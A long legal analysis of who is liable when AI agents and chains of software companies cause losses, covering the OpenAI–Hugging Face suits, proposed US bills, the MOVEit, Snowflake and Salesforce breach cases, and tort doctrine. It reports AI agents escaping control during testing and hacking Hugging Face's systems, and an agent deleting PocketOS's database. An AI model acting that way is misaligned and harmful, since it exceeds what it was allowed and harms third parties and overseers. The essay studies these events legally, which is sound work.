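Hugging Face is in Z's position. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue, but others have sued.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's claim under California's computer crime statute that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST says that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*) and wants the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST also relies on a new California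 law that bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST may struggle to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime statute lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue for damages, and the servers were Hugging Face's.

California does not have that problem. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in the same court on 16 November, against the same two OpenAI entities. The California Attorney General's office, in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim that a government can bring over a danger to the community as a whole. Bonta alleges that:

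- OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.
- It knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and without proper oversight.
- It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

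Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he can prove there were earlier warning signs, OpenAI will find it hard to describe the break-in as the kind of freak event that troubled the Singapore group. He may not need to address proximity, because a state suing over deceptive business practices or a danger to the public does not have to show that OpenAI should have had it in mind as a potential victim.

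He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. In early December, the case was less than three weeks old and still at the complaint stage. Even if California wins, the orders and penalties it seeks would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

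Neither suit will settle how to divide responsibility along a chain of companies, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents, designed the test and decided which safeguards to leave out. LASST emphasizes this, calling OpenAI "both the developer and deployer". OpenAI cannot blame a system provider for bad instructions or a customer for careless use. In Alice's case, those roles are split among a model developer, a tool provider, Company Y and Alice herself, so each can blame another. California has also named 100 unidentified defendants, a routine step that lets it add parties later, but it has not accused any other company so far.

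Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. This approach assumes that existing law makes them liable, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law".

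The difficulty is that the main federal hacking law requires intent. Singapore's courts faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a glitch led trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority decided what the seller knew by looking at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. That approach is hard to apply to Alice's assistant, because nobody at Company Y was thinking of a break-in when they built it.

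Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing in September that civil law offers more options, citing state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a fault-based rule instead. Roll Call described their AI Agent Accountability Act as forthcoming on 1 October, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote the same day that they had introduced it. It would amend the federal hacking law, and the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its main provisions:

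- An operator would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable in the same way if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

Alice would not be liable under this bill, because she had no such knowledge. The model developer might be. Company Y's liability would depend on whether the final text treats a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model as a developer. The bill would not help Dana, because her assistant did not hack anyone.

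Senator Josh Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, covers more than hacking. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Whether the developer took reasonable care would still matter, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) notes.

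In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closest to what Ohm wants. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc says developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If the draft covers their kind of losses, Z and the people whose documents leaked would benefit more from it than from either Senate bill, because they could hold the developer liable without showing what went wrong inside the agent. The browser company would probably escape liability under all three proposals, unless it counted as a developer of the agent.

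## The MOVEit, Snowflake and Salesforce suits: what a software company owes to strangers

A software company rarely knows the people whose details its customers process with its product. When criminals steal those details and the people affected sue, as some now have, American courts have to decide whether the company owed them a duty of care. This question is close to the proximity problem that divided the Singapore group.

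In the three groups of suits below, personal data passed through several independent companies before criminals stole it. Most of the victims had knowingly dealt with only one of those companies. No AI agent chose the steps, although one of the thefts went through an AI chat tool.

Nearly all the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, which defendants file before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a plausible legal claim. If the defendant loses the motion, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question witnesses, but they still have to prove their allegations before the defendant can be held liable.

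### MOVEit: a flaw at the top of a long chain

Progress Software sells MOVEit, a program for sending large or sensitive files. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in it that had no fix yet. The plaintiffs allege that the attack affected more than 2,600 organisations and exposed more than 93 million records.

Many of those organisations had never bought MOVEit. One typical chain looked like this:

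1. Progress wrote the program and licensed it to its customers.
2. One customer was PBI, a company that checks death records for pension funds and insurers. It used MOVEit to exchange files.
3. A pension fund hired PBI and sent it the names and Social Security numbers of its members. The court calls such a business a "vendor contracting entity". As Levenson (2026), in *MDL Order No. 34*, explains, these businesses neither contracted with Progress nor used MOVEit directly.
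4. The fund might itself be handling the data for somebody else, such as an employer.
5. The pensioner knew the employer and probably the fund, but had no reason to have heard of PBI or Progress.

PocketOS's chain was similar. Railway corresponded to Progress, PocketOS to PBI, the car-rental firms to the pension fund, and the people waiting at the rental counters to the pensioner.

When many federal suits share questions of fact, a panel of judges can send them to one court for pretrial proceedings, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation, or MDL. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* for MOVEit initially covered ten suits in five districts, and the panel soon learned of 91 more in 22 districts. All of them arose from a vulnerability in one program. The panel sent them to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts, who used a smaller set of test cases, called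 bellwethers, to decide the main legal questions first.

On 31 July 2025 she ruled on requests from 15 test defendants to dismiss the claims. MDL Order No. 22 dealt with Progress, and a companion order dealt with the companies further down the chain. She threw out some claims and kept others. Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), from a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, lists the main claims that survived against every group of defendants. They offer a stranger quite different things:

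| Surviving claim | What it could give someone with no contract | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Compensation for careless security | The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and a recoverable loss |
| Third-party beneficiary | Compensation for breach of a contract between two companies | The companies must have meant the contract to benefit people like the claimant |
| Massachusetts consumer protection law (chapter 93A) | Compensation for an unfair or deceptive practice, sometimes doubled or tripled | The practice must have injured the claimant |
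| California unfair competition law | Money back, or an order to stop the practice | No ordinary damages |
| Injunction | An order to improve security | No compensation |

The third-party beneficiary claim relies on the same exception to privity that might have helped PocketOS's rental firms. The claim survived, which suggests that people may sometimes be able to enforce one company's promise to another to keep their data secure. A company can reduce the risk of such claims with a clause like the one in Cursor's business agreement, which denies rights to outsiders.

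Progress is an unusual defendant for a negligence claim over a data breach. The defendant has normally kept the data on its own computers, but many customers ran MOVEit on theirs. For the claim to survive, the complaint had to describe a plausible duty to people whose data Progress did not hold. Such a duty is easier to accept because organisations buy secure file-transfer software to protect sensitive files, so harm to the people named in those files is about the most obvious consequence of a security flaw.

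Progress did not steal anything either, but a thief's decision to steal does not usually excuse a defendant that should have kept the thief out. Causation is also easier to show here than it would be against Dana's registry company, because if the thief got in through the flaw, this theft could not have happened without it.

The judge read the complaint generously, as the rules require at this stage. Hagens Berman quotes a passage about Progress that begins "Read broadly". Progress can still show that it tested its program properly, or that some of the data came from another breach.

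### The companies in the middle

The companion order may matter more for agents than the ruling on Progress, because negligence claims also survived against companies in the middle of the chain. Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* describes the defendants other than Progress as four groups of companies "that used the tool", which is slightly too narrow because the vendor contracting entities only hired someone who used it.

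A pension fund chose PBI and decided which data to send, though it could argue that it did not write, choose or run the faulty program. A court might ask whether the fund checked how PBI protected its files, whether it sent more than PBI needed, and whether anybody deleted the files afterwards. The court could ask these questions even if the fund did not know about the flaw in MOVEit.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to make the vendor contracting entities hand over information about their own cybersecurity practices, and Levenson's order addresses that dispute. The entities have an obvious objection, since the flaw was not in their systems. But a company that checks its suppliers badly may have written policies that show this, and the plaintiffs can't find out without asking. Even a claim that eventually fails can mean years of producing documents for a company in this position.

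The system provider behind Dana's assistant is in a comparable position, but has more control because it chose the assistant's tools. If a pension fund may have to answer for its choice of vendor, the system provider will struggle to argue that it has no responsibility for those tools.

### Snowflake: the thieves had the right passwords

Snowflake rents out cloud storage and computing power for analysing large amounts of data. Between April and June 2024, thieves took data belonging to its corporate clients, including AT&T, Ticketmaster and the retailer Neiman Marcus. More than 500 million people were allegedly affected, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

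The security company Mandiant reported in June 2024 that the thieves had logged in with customers' stolen passwords, on accounts that did not ask for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered that protection but let its customers decide whether to use it. The thefts did not involve a flaw like MOVEit's.

Cloud companies often describe security as a "shared responsibility", in which the host protects its machines and software and the customer controls who logs in. In Snowflake's view, this makes the customer responsible for a stolen password. The plaintiffs cite the same phrase to argue that Snowflake and its clients are jointly responsible for the data. The panel treated that common allegation as a reason to hear the suits together when it sent them to Judge Brian Morris in Montana in October 2024.

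In October 2025 Morris largely rejected two more of Snowflake's motions to dismiss, one against education plaintiffs and one against financial institutions. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students from the Los Angeles school district can pursue negligence and consumer protection claims. Snowflake's client was the district rather than the families. The article attributes the thefts to criminals who "hacked into Snowflake's systems", which is probably imprecise if the thieves used customers' passwords.

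Snowflake therefore could not get out of the case at the start just by showing that the thieves had used valid logins. The rulings weaken the simplest version of the defence that a service worked as documented. If thieves misuse a service in a predictable way, a court may ask why its provider left the safer setting optional. The rulings do not establish that a cloud host must require a second proof of identity, and a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

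PocketOS's Railway token, which had excessive permissions, raises a similar question. In both cases the customer made the immediate mistake, but the host had chosen the default setting and, unlike the customer, could see how thousands of customers used it.

### Salesforce and Drift: a chat agent's keys

Salesforce stores companies' records about their customers. A company can connect Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to those records by granting it an OAuth token, the kind of limited permission that Railway also offers for outside apps. Drift can then use the company's Salesforce account without anyone typing a password.

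Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, reconstructs how thieves used these tokens in August 2025:

1. The thieves obtained tokens belonging to Drift's connections with many different companies. They started using them on about 8 August.
2. They sent Salesforce queries that looked like ordinary traffic from a connected app, and exported accounts, user details and support cases.
3. They searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services. These included credentials for Amazon's cloud and for Snowflake, so one stolen token could lead to a break-in at a company that had no connection with Drift.
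4. Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

Google's researchers later learned that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. They also found that the theft reached other services connected to Drift, and advised treating every token stored in Drift as compromised.

Foulger works for Darktrace, which sells software for detecting such intrusions, and describes what happened at two of its customers. At one, somebody logged in through Drift from an unusual address while the real user was active elsewhere. At the other, the login, the queries and an attempt to delete a record of the export happened within about a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm the action. That approval step slowed the defence, although such steps protect against an agent's mistakes, as PocketOS's case showed.

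Each company could see something useful. Salesforce could see the exports, Salesloft was responsible for the tokens, and the customer could see which of its accounts had logged in. This case resembles an agent's tool calls more closely than MOVEit does, because Salesforce received properly authorised requests from an app its customer had approved. It still differs from Dana's payment, where nobody stole a credential.

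Salesforce has consistently said that nobody breached its platform. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that the company told customers in October 2025 that it would not pay a hacker who was threatening to publish their data, and links the threat to the Drift theft.

### Why there is no national Salesforce case

Thieves ran more than one campaign against Salesforce's customers in 2025, which makes the suits over Salesforce data harder to describe than the theft from Drift. In a campaign separate from the Drift theft, they tricked people into giving them access, which is known as social engineering. Law360's *Data Privacy & Security* seems to combine the two campaigns, since it gives a single date of 28 July and a figure of more than 700 businesses. According to its summary, the plaintiffs allege that Salesforce was the "hub" and that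 its lax security exposed "spoke" clients such as the credit bureau TransUnion.

The panel did not accept that picture as a reason to bring the suits together. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer*, filed in December 2025, concerns the social-engineering attacks and does not mention Drift. Plaintiffs had asked it to combine 41 suits against Salesforce and several of its customers. It refused for these reasons:

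- The thieves had tricked employees at each customer separately, and had not exploited Salesforce itself with consequences further down the chain. Each case would turn on which employee responded and what training and procedures that customer had.
- Most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce at all.
- Some of the customers competed with each other, which would make it awkward to exchange confidential documents in one case.
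- The suits were already gathering in each defendant's home district.
- Salesforce and the customers it had supposedly exposed all preferred separate cases. Even the plaintiffs who had asked for a combined case had tried to withdraw their request.

The panel counted 54 suits against TransUnion and did combine them in Illinois, because they came from one breach. Seven of the suits it moved there from Northern California also named Salesforce. Salesforce asked to have the claims against it separated, but the panel left that decision to the judge in Illinois.

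Snowflake's suits had also involved separate customers and access through their accounts, yet the panel had combined them. An important difference was that every Snowflake suit accused Snowflake of poor security, so its conduct was a common question. The panel's description of the Salesforce attacks supports Salesforce's defence to some extent, but the panel was deciding where to hold the suits and made no finding about whether Salesforce had been careless.

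Victims of agents could face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose 500 people lost money after their assistants combined tools badly, and each assistant had used a different set of companies' services. A panel might combine the suits if they all accused one model developer of the same defect, but it would probably refuse if each suit concerned a different combination of services. Every victim would then need a separate investigation into a chain of companies, and few lawyers would take that work for a loss of a few thousand dollars.

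In January 2026, with the parties' agreement, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley combined 13 of the suits against Salesforce in Northern California, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce moved to dismiss the combined complaint on 22 May. As of that day, the docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) listed the hearing for 29 October 2026.

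In October 2024 another judge in the same district let a negligence claim go ahead against Accellion, whose file-transfer program, like MOVEit, had alleged security flaws. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) reports the judge's view that Accellion could plausibly have owed consumers a duty of care. The decision should help the plaintiffs suing Salesforce establish a duty, but it is less help in proving carelessness, because Salesforce denies that its product had any such flaw. The timing is also discouraging for victims, since the Accellion plaintiffs sued in February 2021 and took more than three and a half years to get past the first stage on negligence.

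### Who has paid so far

Most of the settlements on record involve companies that handled the data directly, not the company that made the software. The National Student Clearinghouse, which handles student records, agreed to pay $9.95 million over the MOVEit theft, and Law360 reports that the court gave final approval in May 2025. Another proposed class settlement in the MOVEit litigation followed in March 2026 (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval*, 2026).

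In the Snowflake litigation, the retailer Advance Auto Parts reached a settlement that received preliminary approval in May 2025. The Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake ended in December 2025, when both sides asked the Montana court to dismiss them permanently. Parties often do this after a private settlement, but the request alone does not prove that Snowflake paid.

Two Air France customers dropped their suit against the airline in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025).

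A settlement sets no precedent, and defendants usually settle without admitting fault. If a court eventually holds several companies in one chain liable, they will still have to divide the damages among themselves.

### The economic loss rule and Dana's $50,000

Even a victim who establishes a duty to prevent some kinds of harm may be stopped by the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claimants from recovering financial losses that involve no injury to a person or damage to property.

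The distinction can be fine, as the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on batches it was unable to make during the power cut, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

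Judges worry that financial losses spread too far. Every business on a network can lose money in a power cut, and so can their customers and suppliers. The rule also encourages businesses to deal with financial risks in their contracts. This second argument is less convincing when the victim never had a chance to negotiate with the company responsible, as is usual in a chain of services.

The highest court in Massachusetts, where Progress is based, applied the rule to stolen data in *Cumis Insurance Society v BJ's Wholesale Club* (2009). Thieves had stolen card numbers from a retailer, and credit unions that had no contract with it had to replace the cards. The court treated the replacement cost as purely financial, so it rejected the negligence claim. It also rejected the claim that the retailer's contracts were for the credit unions' benefit.

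Individuals in a data-breach suit can often claim harm beyond lost money, such as lost privacy and hours spent dealing with banks, and some federal courts in California have treated lost time as more than an economic loss. States also differ in their exceptions to the economic loss rule, and a claim under a consumer protection statute may avoid it. The negligence claims in the MOVEit suits have survived so far, but the plaintiffs still have to prove harm that the relevant state's law recognises.

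Dana has no such advantage, because she lost $50,000 but nobody exposed her private data or damaged her property. If she sued the company behind her assistant for negligence, the company would point to its contract with her. In *Sheen v Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court used the economic loss rule to reject a negligence claim over a financial loss that arose from the parties' contract. Dana would be left with her contract claim, which Cursor's standard terms would cap at $120.

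She might do better against a company with which she has no contract. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979) the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, although the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The court considered six factors, which would apply to two of Dana's tool providers roughly as follows:

| Factor | Payment company | Registry company |
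|---|---|---|
| Was the transaction meant to affect Dana? | Yes, it moved her money | Hardly; it answered a general query |
| Was harm to her foreseeable? | Yes, if the account was wrong | Arguably |
| Is it certain that she lost money? | Yes | Yes |
| How close was the conduct to the loss? | It sent the payment | It confirmed a true fact earlier on |
| How blameworthy was the conduct? | More so if it skipped an easy name check | Very little |
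| Would liability prevent future losses? | Probably, by encouraging name checks | Probably not; a register cannot check an invoice |

Dana's negligence claim against the payment company looks possible, but her claim against the registry looks weak. If she accepted the payment company's terms when she connected it to her assistant, *Sheen* could bar her claim against that company too. She might therefore have a stronger negligence claim against the company if she had never accepted its terms.

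Her builder's position is worse. His loss is financial and depends on hers, because if Dana can still pay him, he has suffered only a delay. The California Supreme Court rejected somewhat similar claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. It held that local businesses that had lost customers could not recover purely financial losses from the gas company in negligence. If PocketOS's rental firms sued Railway in California, they would have to show how their case differs, because the loss of a weekend's rentals is also purely financial.

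Singapore has no separate rule for financial harm. Its courts apply the Spandeck test to both financial and physical harm, so Dana's builder could at least argue there that he was close enough to the payment company for it to owe him a duty of care. He would have to explain why a company that had never heard of him should have considered whether he got paid.

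## Joint tortfeasors: when several companies cause one loss

Suppose Dana gets past the economic loss rule and proves that two of the companies behind her payment owed her a duty of care. She still needs to know how much of the $50,000 she can claim from each. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes her the whole sum, though she can collect it only once. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so she has to pursue both to recover the full amount.

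A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong. Courts hold several tortfeasors liable for a whole loss if they acted together, or if they acted separately but caused a loss that can't be divided between them. In a few cases, courts have also helped victims who could not show which of several wrongdoers had harmed them.

### Companies that act together

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an unofficial but influential summary of American common law. Section 876, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), deals with acting in concert. A person is liable for harm that results from somebody else's wrongful conduct if that person:

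- commits a wrongful act in concert with the other, or as part of a common plan;
- knows that the other is breaching a duty, and gives substantial help or encouragement; or
- gives substantial help towards a wrongful result while also breaching a duty of their own to the victim.

Street racing is a typical case. If two drivers race and one hits a pedestrian, the other can be liable too, even though his car touched nobody. The drivers need only a tacit understanding, not a formal agreement.

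Judith Sindell tried to use this rule against the makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. She said they had relied on each other's tests, copied each other's marketing and used a common formula. The court rejected the argument because companies in one industry often imitate each other, and federal law generally required any maker of DES to use that formula. If imitation counted as acting in concert, almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its whole industry.

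Dana's tool providers have even less in common. They all support the Model Context Protocol, but a shared technical standard is much like a shared formula. The mail company did not know the task would involve a registry, so it can hardly have agreed with the registry company to do anything wrong.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies section 876 to the relationship between a user and an agent. It compares delegating a task to an agent with a plan that two people carry out together. The paper takes five conditions for genuinely shared activity from the philosopher Michael Bratman, including that the participants know of each other's intentions, and concedes that current AI systems only imitate such activity. The comparison may help decide whether Dana or her assistant's maker should answer for a bad step, but it does not connect the tool providers to each other, because they did not even appear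 to share a plan.

Two companies that deal with each other directly could still act in concert. Suppose the payment company learned from fraud reports that Dana's assistant regularly paid forged invoices because its maker had carelessly removed the approval step. If the payment company then offered the maker a discount for sending more payments, Dana could argue that it had knowingly encouraged a breach of duty. Merely processing the assistant's payments would probably not be enough.

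### Separate wrongs, one loss

C. H. Landers owned a small lake in Texas, which he had cleaned and stocked with fish. By his account, the East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company's pipeline broke in about April 1949, and at least 10,000 barrels of salt water ran across his land into the lake. At about the same time, a Sun Oil pipe broke nearby, and a stream carried more salt water, mixed with oil, into the lake. The fish died, and Landers valued them at $126.15 or more.

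Because the two companies had not acted in concert, each was liable under the Texas precedent of the time only for the damage it had caused, and Landers had to prove how much that was. Nobody could say whose salt had killed which fish, so he stood to lose against both.

In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court overruled the precedent. It objected that the old rule would let a victim lose everything rather than make one wrongdoer pay too much. Under the new rule, if several parties' wrongful acts together produce an injury that "cannot be apportioned with reasonable certainty", each party is liable for all of it. The victim can sue one or all of them, and those sued can bring in the others. Texas courts still cite *Landers* for the general rule, as one did in 2025.

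English judges follow the same principle. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords quoted Lord Justice Devlin's example of four men who hit someone one after another without planning it together. The victim goes into shock and loses a month's wages. Each attacker owes the whole month's wages because they are a single loss. If each blow also causes a separate injury, only the man who inflicted that injury owes compensation for it.

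*Landers* illustrates this limit. The disposal company's salt water had killed trees and grass before it reached the lake, and Sun Oil was not liable for that damage.

Dana's loss is indivisible because it came from a single transfer, but PocketOS's loss might be divisible. The outage began when the agent deleted the database, and PocketOS then waited until Sunday evening for Railway to recover the data. If a court found that Railway had carelessly taken a day too long, it could treat the cost of that extra day as a separate loss, like the trees and grass, and not hold Anysphere or Anthropic liable for it.

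The word "wrongful" excludes more companies than "indivisible" does. Joint and several liability determines how much a tortfeasor owes, but it does not make a careful company a tortfeasor. If Sun Oil had maintained its pipe properly, it would have owed Landers nothing in negligence, however much salt water escaped. Likewise, Dana's registry company is not liable merely because its correct answer was one of the steps that led to her loss.

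### When the victim cannot show who caused the harm

In November 1945 Charles Summers went hunting quail in California with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. A bird flew up between Summers and the other two men, who both fired towards him from 75 yards away, although they could see him. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it must have come from one gun or the other.

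In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California reversed the usual burden of proving causation, so that each of two hunters had to show he had not fired the shot that injured Summers. Otherwise, both could have avoided liability by blaming each other. Neither could prove it, so each was liable for all of Summers's damages.

The rule has strict conditions. Both men had been negligent towards Summers, and both were in court. In *Durr v. Jewitt*, a California appeal court refused to apply the rule in a case where several vehicles might have damaged a gate before it injured a child. The witnesses had said almost nothing about when or how hard any other vehicle had hit the gate.

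An agent could create a similar problem. Suppose Dana's assistant gives her card number to a hotel tool and an airline tool, both companies store it carelessly, and a thief steals it from one of them. If nobody can tell which, *Summers* would let Dana claim from either. But if the hotel company stored the number properly, she would have to prove that the airline company leaked it. A third possible source, such as a shop where she used the card last month, would also make it harder for her to rely on *Summers*.

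Dana hardly needs *Summers* against the tool providers in the invoice example, because it is clear what each of them did. It is less clear what happened inside the assistant. The model may have accepted the invoice because of its training, or because the system provider instructed it to treat a registered company as genuine. If the model developer and the system provider were both careless, and either mistake alone could have caused the payment, Dana could ask a court to make each of them prove that its own mistake made no difference.

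*Summers* relied on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which might help Dana even more. A patient woke from an operation with an injury and could not know who had caused it. The court allowed the inference that the doctors and nurse who had looked after him had been negligent, and left it to them to explain what had happened. Like the patient, Dana could not watch what happened, and the companies have most of the evidence. But the defendants in *Ybarra* had all looked after the same patient, and the inference is only reasonable for accidents that do not usually happen without carelessness. A model can make a mistake even if its developer and the system provider have both been careful.

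#### Market shares

Sindell had a harder problem than Summers, because about 200 companies had made DES, the drug her mother took during pregnancy. Sindell developed a bladder tumour and other growths as a result, but after so many years she could not identify which company had made her mother's pills. Only five companies were before the court on appeal, and it was quite possible that none of them had.

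The court therefore would not apply *Summers* unchanged, but it also did not want to leave her without compensation. By four votes to three, it created a new rule. If a victim sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug that her mother might have taken, each of them owes a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can show that it did not make the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

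Sindell claimed $1 million in compensation. If the court set her damages at that amount and the companies she sued together held 90% of the market, she would receive $900,000. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 and would not have to cover the missing makers' shares. The court did not say this outright in 1980, but it confirmed in 1988 that the liability was several.

Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay even when it much more likely than not had nothing to do with the injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

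That answer works because the pills were interchangeable. The mail, registry and payment companies did different jobs for Dana, so their market shares don't show who caused her loss. Competing AI models do similar jobs, but they are not identical and may fail in different ways. The rule would fit better if dozens of companies hosted identical copies of one faulty tool and a victim could not find out which copy her agent had used.

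#### Shares of a risk

The equivalent English cases concern mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. It typically appears decades after the victim breathed in the fibres, and several employers may have exposed him to them. Doctors cannot tell which employer's fibres caused the cancer.

Under the ordinary test, a claimant has to show that he would probably not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's breach. The House of Lords made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). One of the claimants, Mr Matthews, had cancer and had worked with asbestos for more than one employer. Two of them admitted breaching their duty to him, but each could point out that someone else's asbestos dust might have caused the cancer. The Lords held that, for victims in his position, it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk of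 the disease.

Lord Bingham limited his ruling to cases that met six conditions. For example, the employers must have breached a duty to protect the worker from asbestos dust, and the court must be able to rule out other causes of the disease.

*Barker* concerned how much each employer owed. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two companies and later on his own account. One of the companies was insolvent, so the other, Corus, faced paying all the damages. The House of Lords decided that an employer liable only for increasing a risk should pay only for its share of that risk. It also held that the exception applies only if every possible cause worked by the same mechanism, so it would not help someone whose lung cancer might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

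This was hard on some families. Insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of the time Mr Patterson, another of the workers, was exposed to asbestos. If a court divided the risk by time alone, his family could collect less than 17% of the damages.

In the same year, Parliament passed the *Compensation Act 2006*, and section 3 makes each responsible person liable for the whole of the damage in mesothelioma cases. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that this restored joint and several liability. *Barker* still matters for other diseases. The At Work Partnership reports that in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks*, a 2016 case about lung cancer from asbestos, the employers owed only their own shares because the Act did not apply.

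An agent's victim would struggle to use the exception. A mail filter that lets a forgery through and a payment company that fails to check a name contribute to a loss in different ways, so they probably fail the same-mechanism condition. The judges were also concerned with gaps in scientific knowledge, but if Dana cannot prove her case because nobody kept a log, the gap is in the companies' records. Whether training or instructions made the model trust the invoice is a question closer to *Fairchild*, since science may not yet be able to answer it. Even so, extending a rule about asbestos to purely financial losses would be a large step.

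### Where one company still owes everything

American states have cut back joint and several liability to very different degrees since *Landers*. California has kept it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but a 1986 ballot measure made each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic harm such as pain and distress. In Texas, a defendant usually owes only its own percentage of the damages, unless the jury finds it more than 50% responsible. Florida abolished most joint and several liability in 2006.

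England keeps the full rule for indivisible harm, apart from cases like *Barker*. Germany has written the same rule into its Civil Code. Under section 840, several people responsible for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, and section 830 extends this to cases where nobody can tell which of several participants caused the harm, much like *Summers*. But the code's main negligence provision, section 823(1), protects interests such as health and property and does not cover purely financial loss, so Dana might not be able to rely on section 840.

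The differences become clear if two of the companies in Dana's case were careless. Suppose her assistant had previously paid the builder at a different account. The system provider knew from its own tests that the assistant overlooked changed account details, but released it without an approval step. The payment company had a tool that compares the payee's name with the name on the account, but had switched it off for payments made by agents to save time. Either precaution would have stopped the payment, so each company's failure passes the "but for" test. The mail and registry companies did nothing wrong.

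Suppose also that a court puts 60% of the responsibility on the system provider and 40% on the payment company. Dana's contract limits her claim against the system provider to $120, as in the earlier example, but she never accepted the payment company's terms. If each legal system recognised her negligence claim against the payment company, she could collect these amounts:

| Place | Rule for this loss | From the payment company | From both together |
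|---|---|---|---|
| California | Joint and several | Up to $50,000 | $50,000 |
| England | Joint and several | Up to $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Germany | Joint and several | Up to $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Texas | Several, for a company at 50% or less | $20,000 | $20,120 |
| Florida | Several | $20,000 | $20,120 |

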